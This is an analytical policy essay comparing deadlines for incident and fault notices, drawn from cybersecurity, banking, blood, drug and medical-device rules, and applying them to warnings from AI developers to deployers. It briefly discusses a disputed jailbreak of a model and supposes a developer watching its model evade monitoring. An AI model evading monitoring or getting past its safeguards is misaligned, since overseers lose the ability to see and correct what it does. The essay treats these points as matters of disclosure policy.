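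These reasons apply less to a developer with a list of paying customers. It can write to them privately and recommend a precaution without explaining how to exploit the fault. For example, a hospital can ask a pharmacist to check every prescription without knowing which prompt makes the model fail.

If a manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the CRA allows the response teams to do so themselves when this is proportionate and necessary to limit the harm. They can act more quickly than an authority with no prior information, because they already have the manufacturer's advice for users from the 72-hour report. But the deadline is only "timely", so the teams must judge when the manufacturer has waited too long.

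Manufacturers might also hesitate to report because they fear lawsuits. Under Article 17(4), reporting does not by itself increase their liability. This protection covers reports to authorities but does not mention notices to users, although a company has more reason to fear a lawsuit from a customer than from ENISA. A rule on AI warnings would be better if it covered both reports to authorities and notices to users.

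#### Would the Act cover an AI model?

The EU Cyber Resilience Act would mostly not cover AI models. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, software that people reach only through a browser is not itself a product under the Act, which excludes an AI model used only through a website. Medical devices are also exempt, including the hospital's prescription checker if it counts as one. The Act also excludes free and open-source software that nobody monetises, which would exclude some open-weight models, depending on their licences.

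The Act could still apply when a company sells a program with built-in AI for customers to install. But the Act deals with security, so a program that miscalculated children's doses without being attacked would not obviously qualify. Even a security flaw does not have to be reported until there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. Under an equivalent AI rule, a developer whose own tests revealed a way to bypass a model's safeguards would not have to report it, although this may be the best time to warn deployers.

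#### The first two months

ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September, the day the duties began. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version accepts reports only through a web form in English, and company software cannot file them automatically. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong country's response team may have its report invalidated and have to file again. But a representative can file up to 20 reports before their link to the company must be verified, so this check shouldn't delay an urgent warning.

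The authorities also have a backup for when the reporting platform fails. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives an emergency email address that works only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline, and manufacturers must still file formally once it is back. An AI developer needs a similar backup if it normally warns deployers through a service it may have to shut down.

Many manufacturers may not have known about the deadline. Greenbone, which sells security software, cites a survey in *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research. It found that 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the previous year.

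Regulators will also find it hard to tell which manufacturers reported late. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the platform does not record when the manufacturer became aware of the problem, so the manufacturer has to prove this from its own records. The form therefore contains only one of the two dates a regulator needs to prove that a report was late. Adding a field for the time of awareness would be an easy improvement, although a company could still enter a time that suits it.

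There appear to be no public figures yet on how many manufacturers have met the deadlines, and there may be none for some time. ENISA's first report on trends in product security is due by September 2028. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, but its fines, like most of its other rules, appear to apply only from December 2027. For the first 15 months, companies may therefore have little fear of punishment.

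### American rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), an American law from 2022, gives companies 72 hours to report most attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report ransom payments. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that the incident has happened, and the 24 hours start when it pays the ransom.

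Nobody has to meet these deadlines yet, because they take effect only through a rule that CISA has not finished. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, notes that the agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule. It then missed a September 2026 target and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

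More than four years after CIRCIA set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, companies still don't have a duty to report under it, partly because the rule would cover so many organisations. CISA estimated that its 2024 draft would cover about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and businesses objected to the cost and to the overlap with other federal reports. Because the statute fixes the deadline, the arguments have been about who must report and what counts as an incident.

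CIRCIA does not require a company to warn its customers. CISA can use the reports to alert other likely targets, but it may not know who a supplier's customers are. The state offices that receive AI incident reports may not know either.

American banks and their service providers both have to report computer-security incidents. Since May 2022, a bank has had to tell its main federal regulator about a serious incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. A service provider must notify each affected bank "as soon as possible" once it determines that an incident has disrupted its service for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. Regulators first proposed "immediately" for service providers, but changed it after companies objected that they needed time to assess what had happened.

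The provider must notify a contact the bank has chosen in advance. If the bank has not named one, the provider must notify the bank's chief executive and chief information officer, or two people with comparable responsibilities. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, the time limit for an American bank to inform its regulator. Naming a contact in advance would have taken little effort and avoided most of that delay.

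The four-hour test works better for interruptions than for wrong answers. If a cyberattack on a supplier took a bank's AI tool offline for a day, the supplier would have to tell the bank. If the tool stayed online but began to give staff bad advice on which payments to block, the test would probably not apply.

### A breach discovered on Monday morning

A hypothetical breach shows how the deadlines add up along a supply chain. At 09:00 on Monday, a European cloud company discovers that an intruder has copied files from its servers, including patient letters that a software company stores there for a hospital. The cloud company must report the breach to its national response team under NIS2, and to the software company under the GDPR and their contract. The software company must tell the hospital, and the hospital must tell its data protection authority.

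If each supplier takes three days to pass on the warning, neither has an obvious reason to think this breaks the law, because each can say it spent the time checking which files the intruder had copied.

| Time | National response team | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Knows that there is an incident and that it looks malicious | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Has an initial assessment of severity and impact | Receives its first warning | Knows nothing |
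| Sunday, 09:00 | Can ask for an update | Has identified the hospital's files | Receives its first warning |
| A month after Thursday's report | Has the likely root cause and the measures taken | Has whatever the cloud company chose or agreed to share | Has whatever the software company passed on |

The hospital's own 72 hours begin on Sunday and end at 09:00 the following Wednesday, nine days after the breach was discovered. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must inform them without undue delay, but it could not have started telling them before Sunday.

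A European bank that uses the same software company also hears about the incident on Sunday morning, after its suppliers have taken six days to pass on the news. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00, it must report to the supervisor within four hours, by 17:00.

A contract can shorten the wait. If both suppliers had promised to pass on a warning within 24 hours, the software company would have known by the same time on Tuesday and the hospital by the same time on Wednesday. Each additional supplier could still add as much as a day. To avoid this, a supplier could forward the first message as soon as it arrives and work out later which of its customers are affected. Some customers would then receive warnings that did not concern them, but the hospital could know on Monday afternoon.

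### What AI rules could borrow

| Rule | Report to the authority | Notice to customers or users | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours where feasible; 96 proposed | Processor to controller, and controller to people at high risk: "without undue delay" | In force |
| NIS2 | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the second report | "Without undue delay", where appropriate; covers some threats as well as incidents | In force through national laws, some of them late |
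| DORA | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; then 72 hours and one month, each from the previous report | "Without undue delay", if clients' financial interests are affected | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or one month after the second report | "After becoming aware" | Reporting and user notices in force |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | None | Awaiting final rule |
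| US banking rule | 36 hours after determination | Service provider to bank: "as soon as possible" | In force |

Staged reporting is the easiest part of these rules to reuse. But the part of the CRA's 72-hour report that is useful to a deployer is the advice on what users can do, so a developer that already has such advice should put it in the first notice. A hospital told after 24 hours only that an incident had occurred, and in which countries, would not know which tool to switch off.

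AI rules could also leave it to each customer, rather than the supplier, to judge how serious the problem is for them. Under the European guidelines a processor leaves that judgement to the controller, and under the American banking rule the provider similarly has to assess only its own service. A developer that suspects that its model gets drug doses wrong should describe the fault and let each hospital decide how much it matters.

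The trigger for the duty needs more change, because under most of these rules the duty starts only after a break-in, an interruption or an attack that exploits a flaw. A model can be dangerous while its service runs normally and nobody is attacking it. NIS2's duty to tell customers how to protect themselves against a threat is a better starting point, but a rule for AI would have to extend it from cyberattacks to dangerous faults in the model itself.

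The CRA also encourages manufacturers, where appropriate, to warn users in a format that software can process automatically. This could work well for hosted models, because a deployer's software already exchanges messages with the developer's servers. If a warning named the faulty version, the hospital's tool could stop approving prescriptions and send them all to a pharmacist, even outside working hours. The hospital would have to choose in advance which warnings should trigger this response, because a false alarm would create a queue at the pharmacy just as quickly.

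## How do medical rules set their deadlines?

Some medical rules set a limit in hours for warning the next organisation in the supply chain, whereas cybersecurity rules rarely set one for warning customers. In the United States, a blood centre has three calendar days to tell hospitals that blood it sent them months ago may carry HIV, and a drug company has 24 hours to warn its trading partners about a counterfeit medicine. The blood rule is the nearest existing model for a 72-hour notice to deployers, because blood centres must send the warning while the danger is only suspected.

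### When a blood donor tests positive

Blood centres test every donation for HIV, but the test can miss a recent infection. If a donor's blood passes in May and fails in September, the donor may already have had the virus in May, and a hospital may have the May donation in its freezer or have given it to a patient. Blood centres call the search for such earlier donations "lookback".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates blood, medicines and medical devices, sets the steps in section 610.46 of its rules. eCFR's *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections* contains the text, and FindLaw also reproduces the part on the hospital's duties.

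| Time limit | Blood centre | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 calendar days after the failed screening test | Searches its records, sets aside earlier donations it still holds and tells hospitals to do the same | Quarantines any of that blood it still has |
| 45 calendar days after the failed screening test | Sends the result of a more specific test | Releases, relabels or destroys the blood |
| 12 weeks after the hospital receives that result | None | If the result is positive, makes reasonable attempts to tell the patients who received the blood, or their doctors |

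The search covers the last donation that passed and any from the 12 months before it, because an infected donor could have passed more than once. When the FDA drafted the current version of the rule, one commenter asked for three months instead of 12. The agency refused in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007), the final rule with its replies to comments, because the virus can come and go in the blood before the tests detect it reliably.

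For the same reason, if an older version of a model has passed only a weaker test, the developer should run the new test on it before a hospital relies on it as a fallback.

The FDA's limit of three calendar days is slightly longer than 72 hours, because the FDA counts three full days and then allows until close of business. If a test fails at nine on Friday morning, the warning is due by the end of Monday's working day. Blood centres and their trade associations had asked for more time, suggesting three working days, five business days or seven calendar days. Some wanted the time to start only once they had identified the earlier donations. The FDA rejected all of these requests, saying that hospitals had to remove the blood quickly and that three days was "reasonable". It offered no measurements to show that three days was better than two or five.

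### Why hospitals hear before anyone is sure

One commenter suggested that blood centres should wait for the more specific test and then send a single, complete notice, which would have meant fewer notices and no false alarms. The FDA insisted on two notices because a hospital could give the blood to a patient before that test was finished. The blood centre may skip the early notice only if the more specific test comes back negative within the three days.

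Hospitals can tolerate false alarms here because quarantine costs little. The FDA estimated it at $66 per blood component, such as a bag of plasma. Even if only one quarantined component in a thousand were infectious, keeping it from a patient would cost $66,000, much less than a lifetime of HIV treatment. If the alarm is false, the hospital puts the bag back into stock.

Quarantine is not always reversible, however. Platelets last about a week, so they would usually expire before a result that can take 45 days. Frozen plasma keeps for a year or more, so it can still be used if the result clears it. Red cells from a donor's previous donation have usually expired or been transfused by the time the donor fails a test, because red cells last up to 42 days and donors normally wait 56 days between donations of whole blood.

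The early notice therefore protects fewer people than it might seem to, and for many patients tracing matters more. But patients hear much later than hospitals, and normally only if the more specific test is positive. After a false alarm, a hospital can put the bag back on the shelf, but a patient who was told early may have spent six weeks believing they might have HIV. It can therefore be justified to tell a hospital about a suspected fault but wait until it is confirmed to tell patients.

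What the recipient can do about the danger also matters. For hepatitis C, the FDA recommended in 1996 that blood centres warn hospitals to quarantine suspect blood, but it did not recommend telling patients who had already received some, because the benefit to them was unclear. It changed its advice in 1998, after treatments and tests had improved.

Under the lookback rule, these steps are also not a recall, and the FDA explains that a lookback does not mean the blood centre made a mistake. This is sensible because it makes early warnings easier to send. An AI developer's lawyers would have less reason to delay a notice if sending one were not legally an admission of fault.

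### A deadline inside the hospital's contract

The blood centre's deadline also appears in a second set of rules. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, must meet conditions set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a hospital that regularly buys blood from an outside supplier to have an agreement under which the supplier must warn the hospital within three calendar days.

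Before 2007, the agreement only had to require the blood bank to notify the hospital "promptly". CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) replaced that word with the three-day limit to make the duty clearer. At the same time, regulators extended the deadline for the follow-up result from 30 days to 45. The FDA thought laboratories could finish the tests in 30 days, but blood centres needed more time to pass on the results.

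This arrangement would help small hospitals that have to accept an AI supplier's standard terms. If every hospital needed a warning clause to be paid, suppliers would have to offer one or lose the whole market. Contracts further up the supply chain would still need their own warning clauses.

The blood rule also required little that was new. According to the FDA, the blood centres it inspected were already voluntarily following its draft guidance on hepatitis C when the rule appeared. However, the FDA noted that some establishments had not adopted every step, in particular telling patients. Voluntary practice had worked fairly well between organisations but less well in reaching patients, who cost about $118 each to trace and inform.

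### Counterfeit and stolen medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act sets a shorter limit than the blood rule. A manufacturer, repackager, wholesaler or pharmacy that determines that a medicine is "illegitimate" must tell the FDA and the relevant immediate trading partners within 24 hours. According to the form instructions in FDA (2025), a medicine may be illegitimate because it is counterfeit, stolen, diverted from its intended market, deliberately adulterated, unfit for distribution or part of a fraudulent sale.

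The 24-hour rule can be slower than the three-day blood rule. Suppose a pharmacist notices a suspicious vial on Monday and a laboratory takes five days to show that it is counterfeit. The 24 hours start on Saturday, so the wholesaler hears by Sunday, whereas under a rule like the one for blood it would have heard by Thursday. The pharmacy must quarantine its own suspect stock during the investigation, but other pharmacies may be selling vials from the same batch.

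Manufacturers have a stricter duty, which makes sense because they know the product best. According to a Federal Register notice (FDA, 2015), their 24 hours can also start earlier, when they judge a product to be at "high risk" of being illegitimate or when the agency or another company in the chain tells them that it is. An AI rule could similarly require the developer to warn on strong suspicion, while a reseller would only have to pass on what it was told.

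AI rules could easily copy two details of the drug system. The FDA's form has separate fields for the date of the company's determination and the date of the notification, so an official can see at once whether the report was late. The EU's platform for reporting software flaws lacks the first date. The drug system also lets a company ask to end a notification once it is no longer needed. Without such a procedure, a hospital that received several AI warnings a year would have to guess which ones still applied.

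### Unexpected reactions in drug trials

A company that tests a new drug (the sponsor) depends on doctors at many hospitals to give it to patients and watch for side effects. American rules require these doctors, known as investigators, to report serious problems to the sponsor immediately. Once the sponsor determines that it has evidence of a new serious risk, it has 15 calendar days to warn the FDA and every investigator in the trial.

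If a patient dies or nearly dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days. This shorter limit doesn't apply to notifying the investigators, who give the drug to the next patient.

The sponsor has a complete list of investigators and could email them all in a minute, so 15 days seems long for a danger this serious. The best argument for it is that the sponsor needs time to check whether the drug was responsible. Trial patients are often very ill, so a death may have nothing to do with the drug, and the sponsor may need to compare cases across hospitals or find out whether the patient was taking a placebo. Sending every report without this check would make the important warnings easy to miss. Even with it, an FDA audit found that most of the reports it sampled were uninformative. Sponsors can change a trial immediately to protect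 patients from an obvious hazard, so the 15-day limit is for cases where the danger is harder to establish.

### Medicine recalls in Britain

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, classifies defective medicines by how quickly pharmacies and hospitals must act.

| Class | Danger to patients | Action required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening or serious | Immediately, including at night and weekends |
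| 2 | Possible harm, but not life-threatening or serious | Within 48 hours |
| 3 | Harm unlikely | Within 5 days |
| 4 | No serious threat, such as a minor misprint on a leaflet | No recall; staff should take care when using the medicine |

These limits apply to the people who receive the warning. Most AI and cybersecurity rules limit only how long the sender can take, and such a limit would not have got Services Australia to open OpenAI's email any sooner. Recipients can also see from the grade how to treat the message. For example, a night manager who sees "Class 1" knows to wake the pharmacist without having to judge the chemistry.

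AI notices could use similar grades, but any grade a developer chose would have to be provisional. Unlike the MHRA, which knows what each medicine is for, a developer often doesn't know what its customers use a model for.

### Faulty devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Article 73 of the AI Act has the same three deadlines, but for different categories of incident.

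| What happened | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | No separate category |
| Widespread breach of the AI Act's rules, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate category | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Unexpected serious decline in a person's health | 10 days | 15 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

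The definition of a serious incident matters more than these differences. Under the device rules, it includes a malfunction that might have led to death or serious harm, or might do so in future. If a pharmacist caught a dangerous dose before a child received it, the device maker would probably still have to report the error. Under the AI Act, the harm must have happened. For AI systems that are medical devices, however, the Act leaves most health incidents to the device rules. If the hospital's prescription checker counts as a medical device, its maker would therefore have to report near misses that makers of other high-risk AI systems would not.

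Users of a device learn about a fault from a field safety notice, a letter in which the manufacturer describes the problem and what to do about it. The manufacturer must send one when it takes corrective action, such as a repair or recall, to reduce the risk of serious incidents. It must do so "without delay", but the rules don't set a number of days. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer first sends a draft to the authority, which can comment on it. This review should make the notices clearer, but hospitals receive them later as a result.

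Revising a notice can also cause confusion. Philips (2019) said in a letter that it had changed a field safety notice about battery use several times. The FDA had worried that users would not know whether to follow the original instructions or those in a later revision, so Philips wrote another version explaining how the two were related. Developers that send AI warnings in stages will have the same problem unless they say in each new message which earlier instructions it replaces.

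### Device recalls in the United States

American device makers usually start a recall by writing to their customers. They must then report it to the FDA within 10 working days, according to Citeline's *Philips hit by new FDA warning*. The letter to customers has no such deadline, but customers still often hear before the regulator does, whereas under most AI laws the regulator hears first.

A recall can leave the product in use. In September 2025 Philips wrote to hospitals about an X-ray system that could lose its image because a control board might corrode. According to the FDA's record, Philips asked hospitals to circulate the letter to all users and told them they could continue to use the system as instructed. A similar notice, which describes a fault and lets customers keep using the product with care, would suit many problems with AI models.

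The decision to start a recall is almost entirely the manufacturer's. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the report recommended assessing whether the FDA needs new powers to make manufacturers follow its advice on carrying out recalls.

The FDA used to publish many warnings only after it had reviewed and classified a recall. In November 2024 it began issuing "early alerts" for some types of device, soon after learning of a potentially high-risk problem and before completing its review. It extended them to all devices in September 2025. The alerts have no deadline in hours, but they are a useful second way to deliver a warning if the manufacturer's letter fails to do so.

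### The Philips breathing machines

On 14 June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night. The foam that reduced noise in the devices could break down into particles and chemicals that the user might inhale. The press reported in early 2022 that the recall covered over 5 million devices, but the FDA later put the number at 15 million worldwide.

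ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints before the recall without notifying the FDA. In April 2021, at least 45 days before the recall began, Philips told the agency that it intended to act. The FDA issued its own public alert on 30 June, 16 days after the recall began.

Philips sold many of the machines through medical equipment suppliers, who knew the patients. To check whether the warning was getting through, the FDA contacted 182 of these suppliers and found that 28, or about 15%, did not know about the recall. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA emailed Philips about this on 8 September and 29 October and got no reply. In November Philips produced a spreadsheet with "delivery confirmation" for 23 of the 28, but the spreadsheet had no dates, so it did not show whether Philips had written to them before or after the FDA complained.

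The FDA replied that proof of delivery doesn't show that anyone has read a notice. It wanted better evidence, such as a returned form or a record of a telephone conversation. This is a good standard for AI notices too. A developer's server log can show that an email arrived at a hospital, but the hospital is protected only when someone with the authority to change the prescription tool has seen the email.

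On 10 March 2022, almost nine months after the recall began, the FDA ordered Philips to notify everyone concerned. The same day, Philips said it had already reached the "vast majority" of American users and that owners had registered about 2.6 million devices, as HME News reported. Drugwatch's *FDA* (2022) cites an FDA estimate that only half of the people with recalled devices had registered for a replacement. Some users may have read the warning and not registered, so neither figure shows how many had received it or how many were still using the machines without knowing about the foam.

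The order gave Philips 45 days to notify all users, suppliers, distributors, retailers and prescribing doctors, according to the FDA's announcement. Philips could either get patients' contact details from a supplier and write to each patient within 30 days of receiving them, or have the supplier confirm that it had contacted every customer within 30 days of hearing from Philips. Philips also had to explain on its website how to register a device and why cleaning one with ozone was risky.

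A 72-hour rule could have brought the formal notice forward by about six weeks if it had applied from April, but it would not have helped Philips find the missing patients. A better rule for a long supply chain would also have required Philips to count how many people had acknowledged the notice and to try another way to reach those who had not.

#### When stopping is also dangerous

Some patients who did get the warning faced a difficult choice because they could not safely sleep or breathe without the machine. The FDA acknowledged that stopping treatment without an alternative could involve significant risks, and in March 2022 it described how Philips would prioritize the patients who most needed replacements. By then, breathing machines were on the FDA's shortage list, and some types stayed there until 2023.

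The repairs introduced new faults. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Philips also gave some repaired sleep apnoea machines incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver another patient's prescription. A hospital should similarly expect new faults in a repaired AI model and test it again before putting it back into use.

### What the deadlines depend on

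Severity explains some of the differences between these rules, most clearly in the British classes. The EU also allows less time for a threat to public health than for a single injury. But severity alone can't explain why a blood centre must warn hospitals about HIV within three days, while the hospital has 12 weeks to tell the patient.

That difference has more to do with whether recipients can undo what they do in response, and how easily the sender can find them.

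| Who warns whom | Time limit | Cost of acting on a false alarm | How easily the sender can find the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blood centre to hospital | 3 calendar days | Plasma waits in a freezer; some platelets expire | Easily, because the centre records where each donation went |
| US hospital to transfusion patient | 12 weeks after the follow-up result | Distress and unnecessary tests | With effort, from old records |
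| US drug company to trading partner | 24 hours after determination | Stock stays off sale for a while | Easily, one step along the chain |
| US trial sponsor to investigator | 15 calendar days after determination | Unnecessary changes to a trial | Easily, from a short list |
| EU device maker to user | "Without delay" | The user may lose a machine they need | Often only through distributors |

When recipients can easily reverse a precaution, the sender can warn them on limited evidence, so the deadline can be short. When the precaution is hard to reverse, it is better to wait for more evidence, unless the danger is growing quickly. The trial rule fits this pattern least well. Investigators are easy to find and could watch patients more closely for a week without much difficulty, so a short preliminary warning in serious cases seems worth having.

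A company that can't easily trace recipients is often given longer to notify them, but it should also start sooner, because each day it delays starting means the last recipient is warned a day later. It would be fairer to set one deadline for starting and another for reaching a given share of recipients. The FDA did something similar when it introduced lookback for hepatitis C. Blood centres had a year to search their historical records, but if they found suspect blood that was still usable, they had three days to stop hospitals using it.

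### How AI models differ from blood bags and devices

A hospital that quarantines a bag of plasma can usually take another from the freezer, but it has no spare language model that does the same job without the same fault. Withdrawing the prescription checker on suspicion would be more like taking away a patient's breathing machine than quarantining plasma. The equivalent of quarantine is a milder precaution, such as asking a pharmacist to check the prescriptions that might be affected.

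Faults in models also spread differently. The FDA estimated that each hepatitis C case in a repeat donor would be linked to about three blood components from earlier donations, whereas a faulty update to a hosted model can reach every deployer on the same day. This favours a limit shorter than three days for the worst faults. However, the developer can often repair the model for everyone at once, which no manufacturer could do with 15 million machines in people's homes.

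Tracing a hosted model to the developer's direct customers is easier than tracing a breathing machine, because the developer has their accounts and can ask each customer to acknowledge a message. To reach anyone further down the chain, the developer depends on those customers, as Philips depended on its suppliers. Developers of open-weight models are in a worse position than Philips, which could at least ask suppliers for a list of patients.

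A blood centre can also settle most alarms with a more specific test. An AI developer may have no such test, and it can be very hard to show that a rare error has gone. Some AI notices would therefore never be clearly confirmed or ruled false alarms, and the developer would have to say how much testing it had done and let deployers decide when to relax their precautions. A careless notice about a model's weak safeguards could also show attackers how to get past them, whereas nobody can use a notice about infected plasma to infect more people.

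#### Lookback for a prescription checker

Suppose that on a Friday a developer's new test suggests that the current version of its model miscalculates doses for children. The previous version passed an older test, but that test contained few children's prescriptions. By Monday evening the developer has warned the software company, which forwards the warning to the hospital. The warning lists both versions as suspect and recommends that a pharmacist check every child's prescription.

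If the hospital handles 40 such prescriptions a day and each check takes five minutes, the checks take a pharmacist about three hours and 20 minutes a day. After ten days and about 33 hours of checks, the developer reports that the current version has the fault and the previous one does not. The hospital switches back to the previous version and searches its logs from the date of the update. It then contacts the families of children who may have had a wrong dose, without frightening the families of children treated before the update.

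If the developer had taken the full 45 days that blood centres have for their second message, the checks would have taken 150 hours of pharmacists' time. Keeping plasma in a freezer costs almost nothing, but each extra day of checks adds to the hospital's costs. The follow-up to an AI warning should therefore come sooner than it does for blood, even if the developer can only report that it is still testing and list which prescriptions no longer need a check.

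## When should the hours start to count?

A blood centre's three days start when a donor's blood fails a screening test, and the laboratory records the date. AI developers rarely have such a clear starting point. A developer might first hear of a fault in an email from a stranger, then spend days finding out whether the fault is real and several more deciding whether it is dangerous. If the developer can start counting only after that, a 72-hour limit can allow a later warning than a one-week limit that starts with the email.

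### One email under six wordings

Suppose that on day 0 an outside researcher emails the developer of the model in the hospital's prescription checker to report that the model sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose for small children. The researcher attaches examples and adds that one child became seriously ill after such a dose. On day 4 the developer's engineers reproduce the mistake in their own tests. On day 9 its safety committee finds that the model is dangerous.

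None of the laws below would require anyone to notify the hospital of this fault within 72 hours. The table uses only each law's start event and counts 72 hours from it.

| Start event | Where the wording comes from | When the hours probably start | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of a credible report | Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for reports from deployers | Day 0 | Day 3 |
| Awareness of the incident, or a likely causal link if that comes sooner | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Day 0 or day 4 | Day 3 or day 4 |
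| Discovery | California SB 53 | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Facts that support a reasonable belief | New York RAISE Act | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Awareness of the breach | GDPR | Day 4 | Day 7 |
| Determination | New York RAISE Act | Day 9 | Day 12 |

California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, doesn't specify whether that means reading a credible claim or confirming it, and most developers would choose confirmation, on day 4. The incident must also meet the law's narrow definition, so a developer could watch its model evade monitoring and still argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it had assessed the risk of catastrophe.

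New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the state's final text, starts the 72 hours either at "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The text does not specify which applies when they fall on different days. Presumably the earlier one does, because otherwise a developer could delay the start by putting off its own determination. In the invented case, the engineers have those facts by day 4, so postponing the committee's decision gains the developer nothing. Refusing to form an opinion wouldn't help either, since the test depends on the facts the developer has learned.

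*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) mentions only the determination. A company that relied on this summary would count from day 9 and could file five days late.

Under the GDPR, the hours start when the controller becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 9/2022 treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and allow a short investigation after an outside tip before the hours start. This standard also suggests starting the count on day 4, provided the engineers start work promptly.

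Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the limit were 72 hours instead of 15 days, a developer that learned of the child's illness on day 0 would have to write by day 3, before its engineers had confirmed anything. But an illness counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to it. The developer could therefore argue that it knew only of an illness on day 0 and didn't know of a serious incident until day 4, when it would have to write immediately.

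The choice of start event moves the notice by up to nine days here, three times the length of the window. A seven-day limit that ran from the email would produce a notice on day 7, three days sooner than a 24-hour limit that ran from the committee's finding. The developer also chooses when its committee meets. If the chair is on holiday and the meeting slips to day 20, a 72-hour limit that runs from the finding doesn't require a notice until day 23.

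The main advantage of counting from receipt is that the developer can't change the date on which the researcher wrote. The drawback is that many outside reports are wrong, and a developer can't investigate every one in three days. It must therefore judge which reports are credible, and researchers have reason to distrust that judgement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act. Gleave also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, so researchers may not know where to send a report about another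 developer's model.

A rule must also specify whose knowledge counts. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator counted the hours from a point before the subsidiary's data protection officer heard of the bug. An AI rule could similarly start the count when any employee or contractor whose job includes handling such reports has the facts.

### Why a dangerous fault is hard to date

The engineers in the example reproduced the fault in four days, but they might easily have failed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct dose on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The hospital's tool also adds its own instructions to each request, and the developer may have updated the model since the researcher tested it.

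Failing to reproduce a rare fault can be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If the model makes the mistake once in every 200 answers, engineers who try 100 times have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.995^100). If they initially thought the researcher had a 50% chance of being right about a fault this frequent, they should still put that chance at about 38% after 100 clean answers. They would need 588 clean answers to bring it below 5%. A developer that closes the case after an afternoon of tests that show no fault may have correctly identified the danger on day 0 and then wrongly dismissed it.

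Even when a behaviour is easy to reproduce, people may disagree about whether it is dangerous. The government and Anthropic disagreed more about how serious Amazon's finding in Fable 5 was than about what Amazon had found. Anthropic distinguishes a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, from a narrow one, which works only in specific circumstances. In the statement reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company described Amazon's finding as potentially a narrow jailbreak. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability.

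The government treated the finding as a national security threat, but Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop every developer from releasing new ones.

The hours would never have started for Fable 5 if they had depended on Anthropic determining that the model was dangerous, because Anthropic concluded that it wasn't. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if any working jailbreak started the hours, developers would have to send notices constantly, mostly about weaknesses that make no difference to the recipient. The start therefore has to depend on some test of seriousness, but a developer shouldn't be able to postpone the notice by disputing the result.

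### How likely must the danger be?

A warning can be worth sending long before anybody has proved the danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If it is not, a warning makes deployers waste C on precautions they didn't need. If it is, silence costs deployers and their users L. The expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of silence is p × L, so the developer should warn when

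p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

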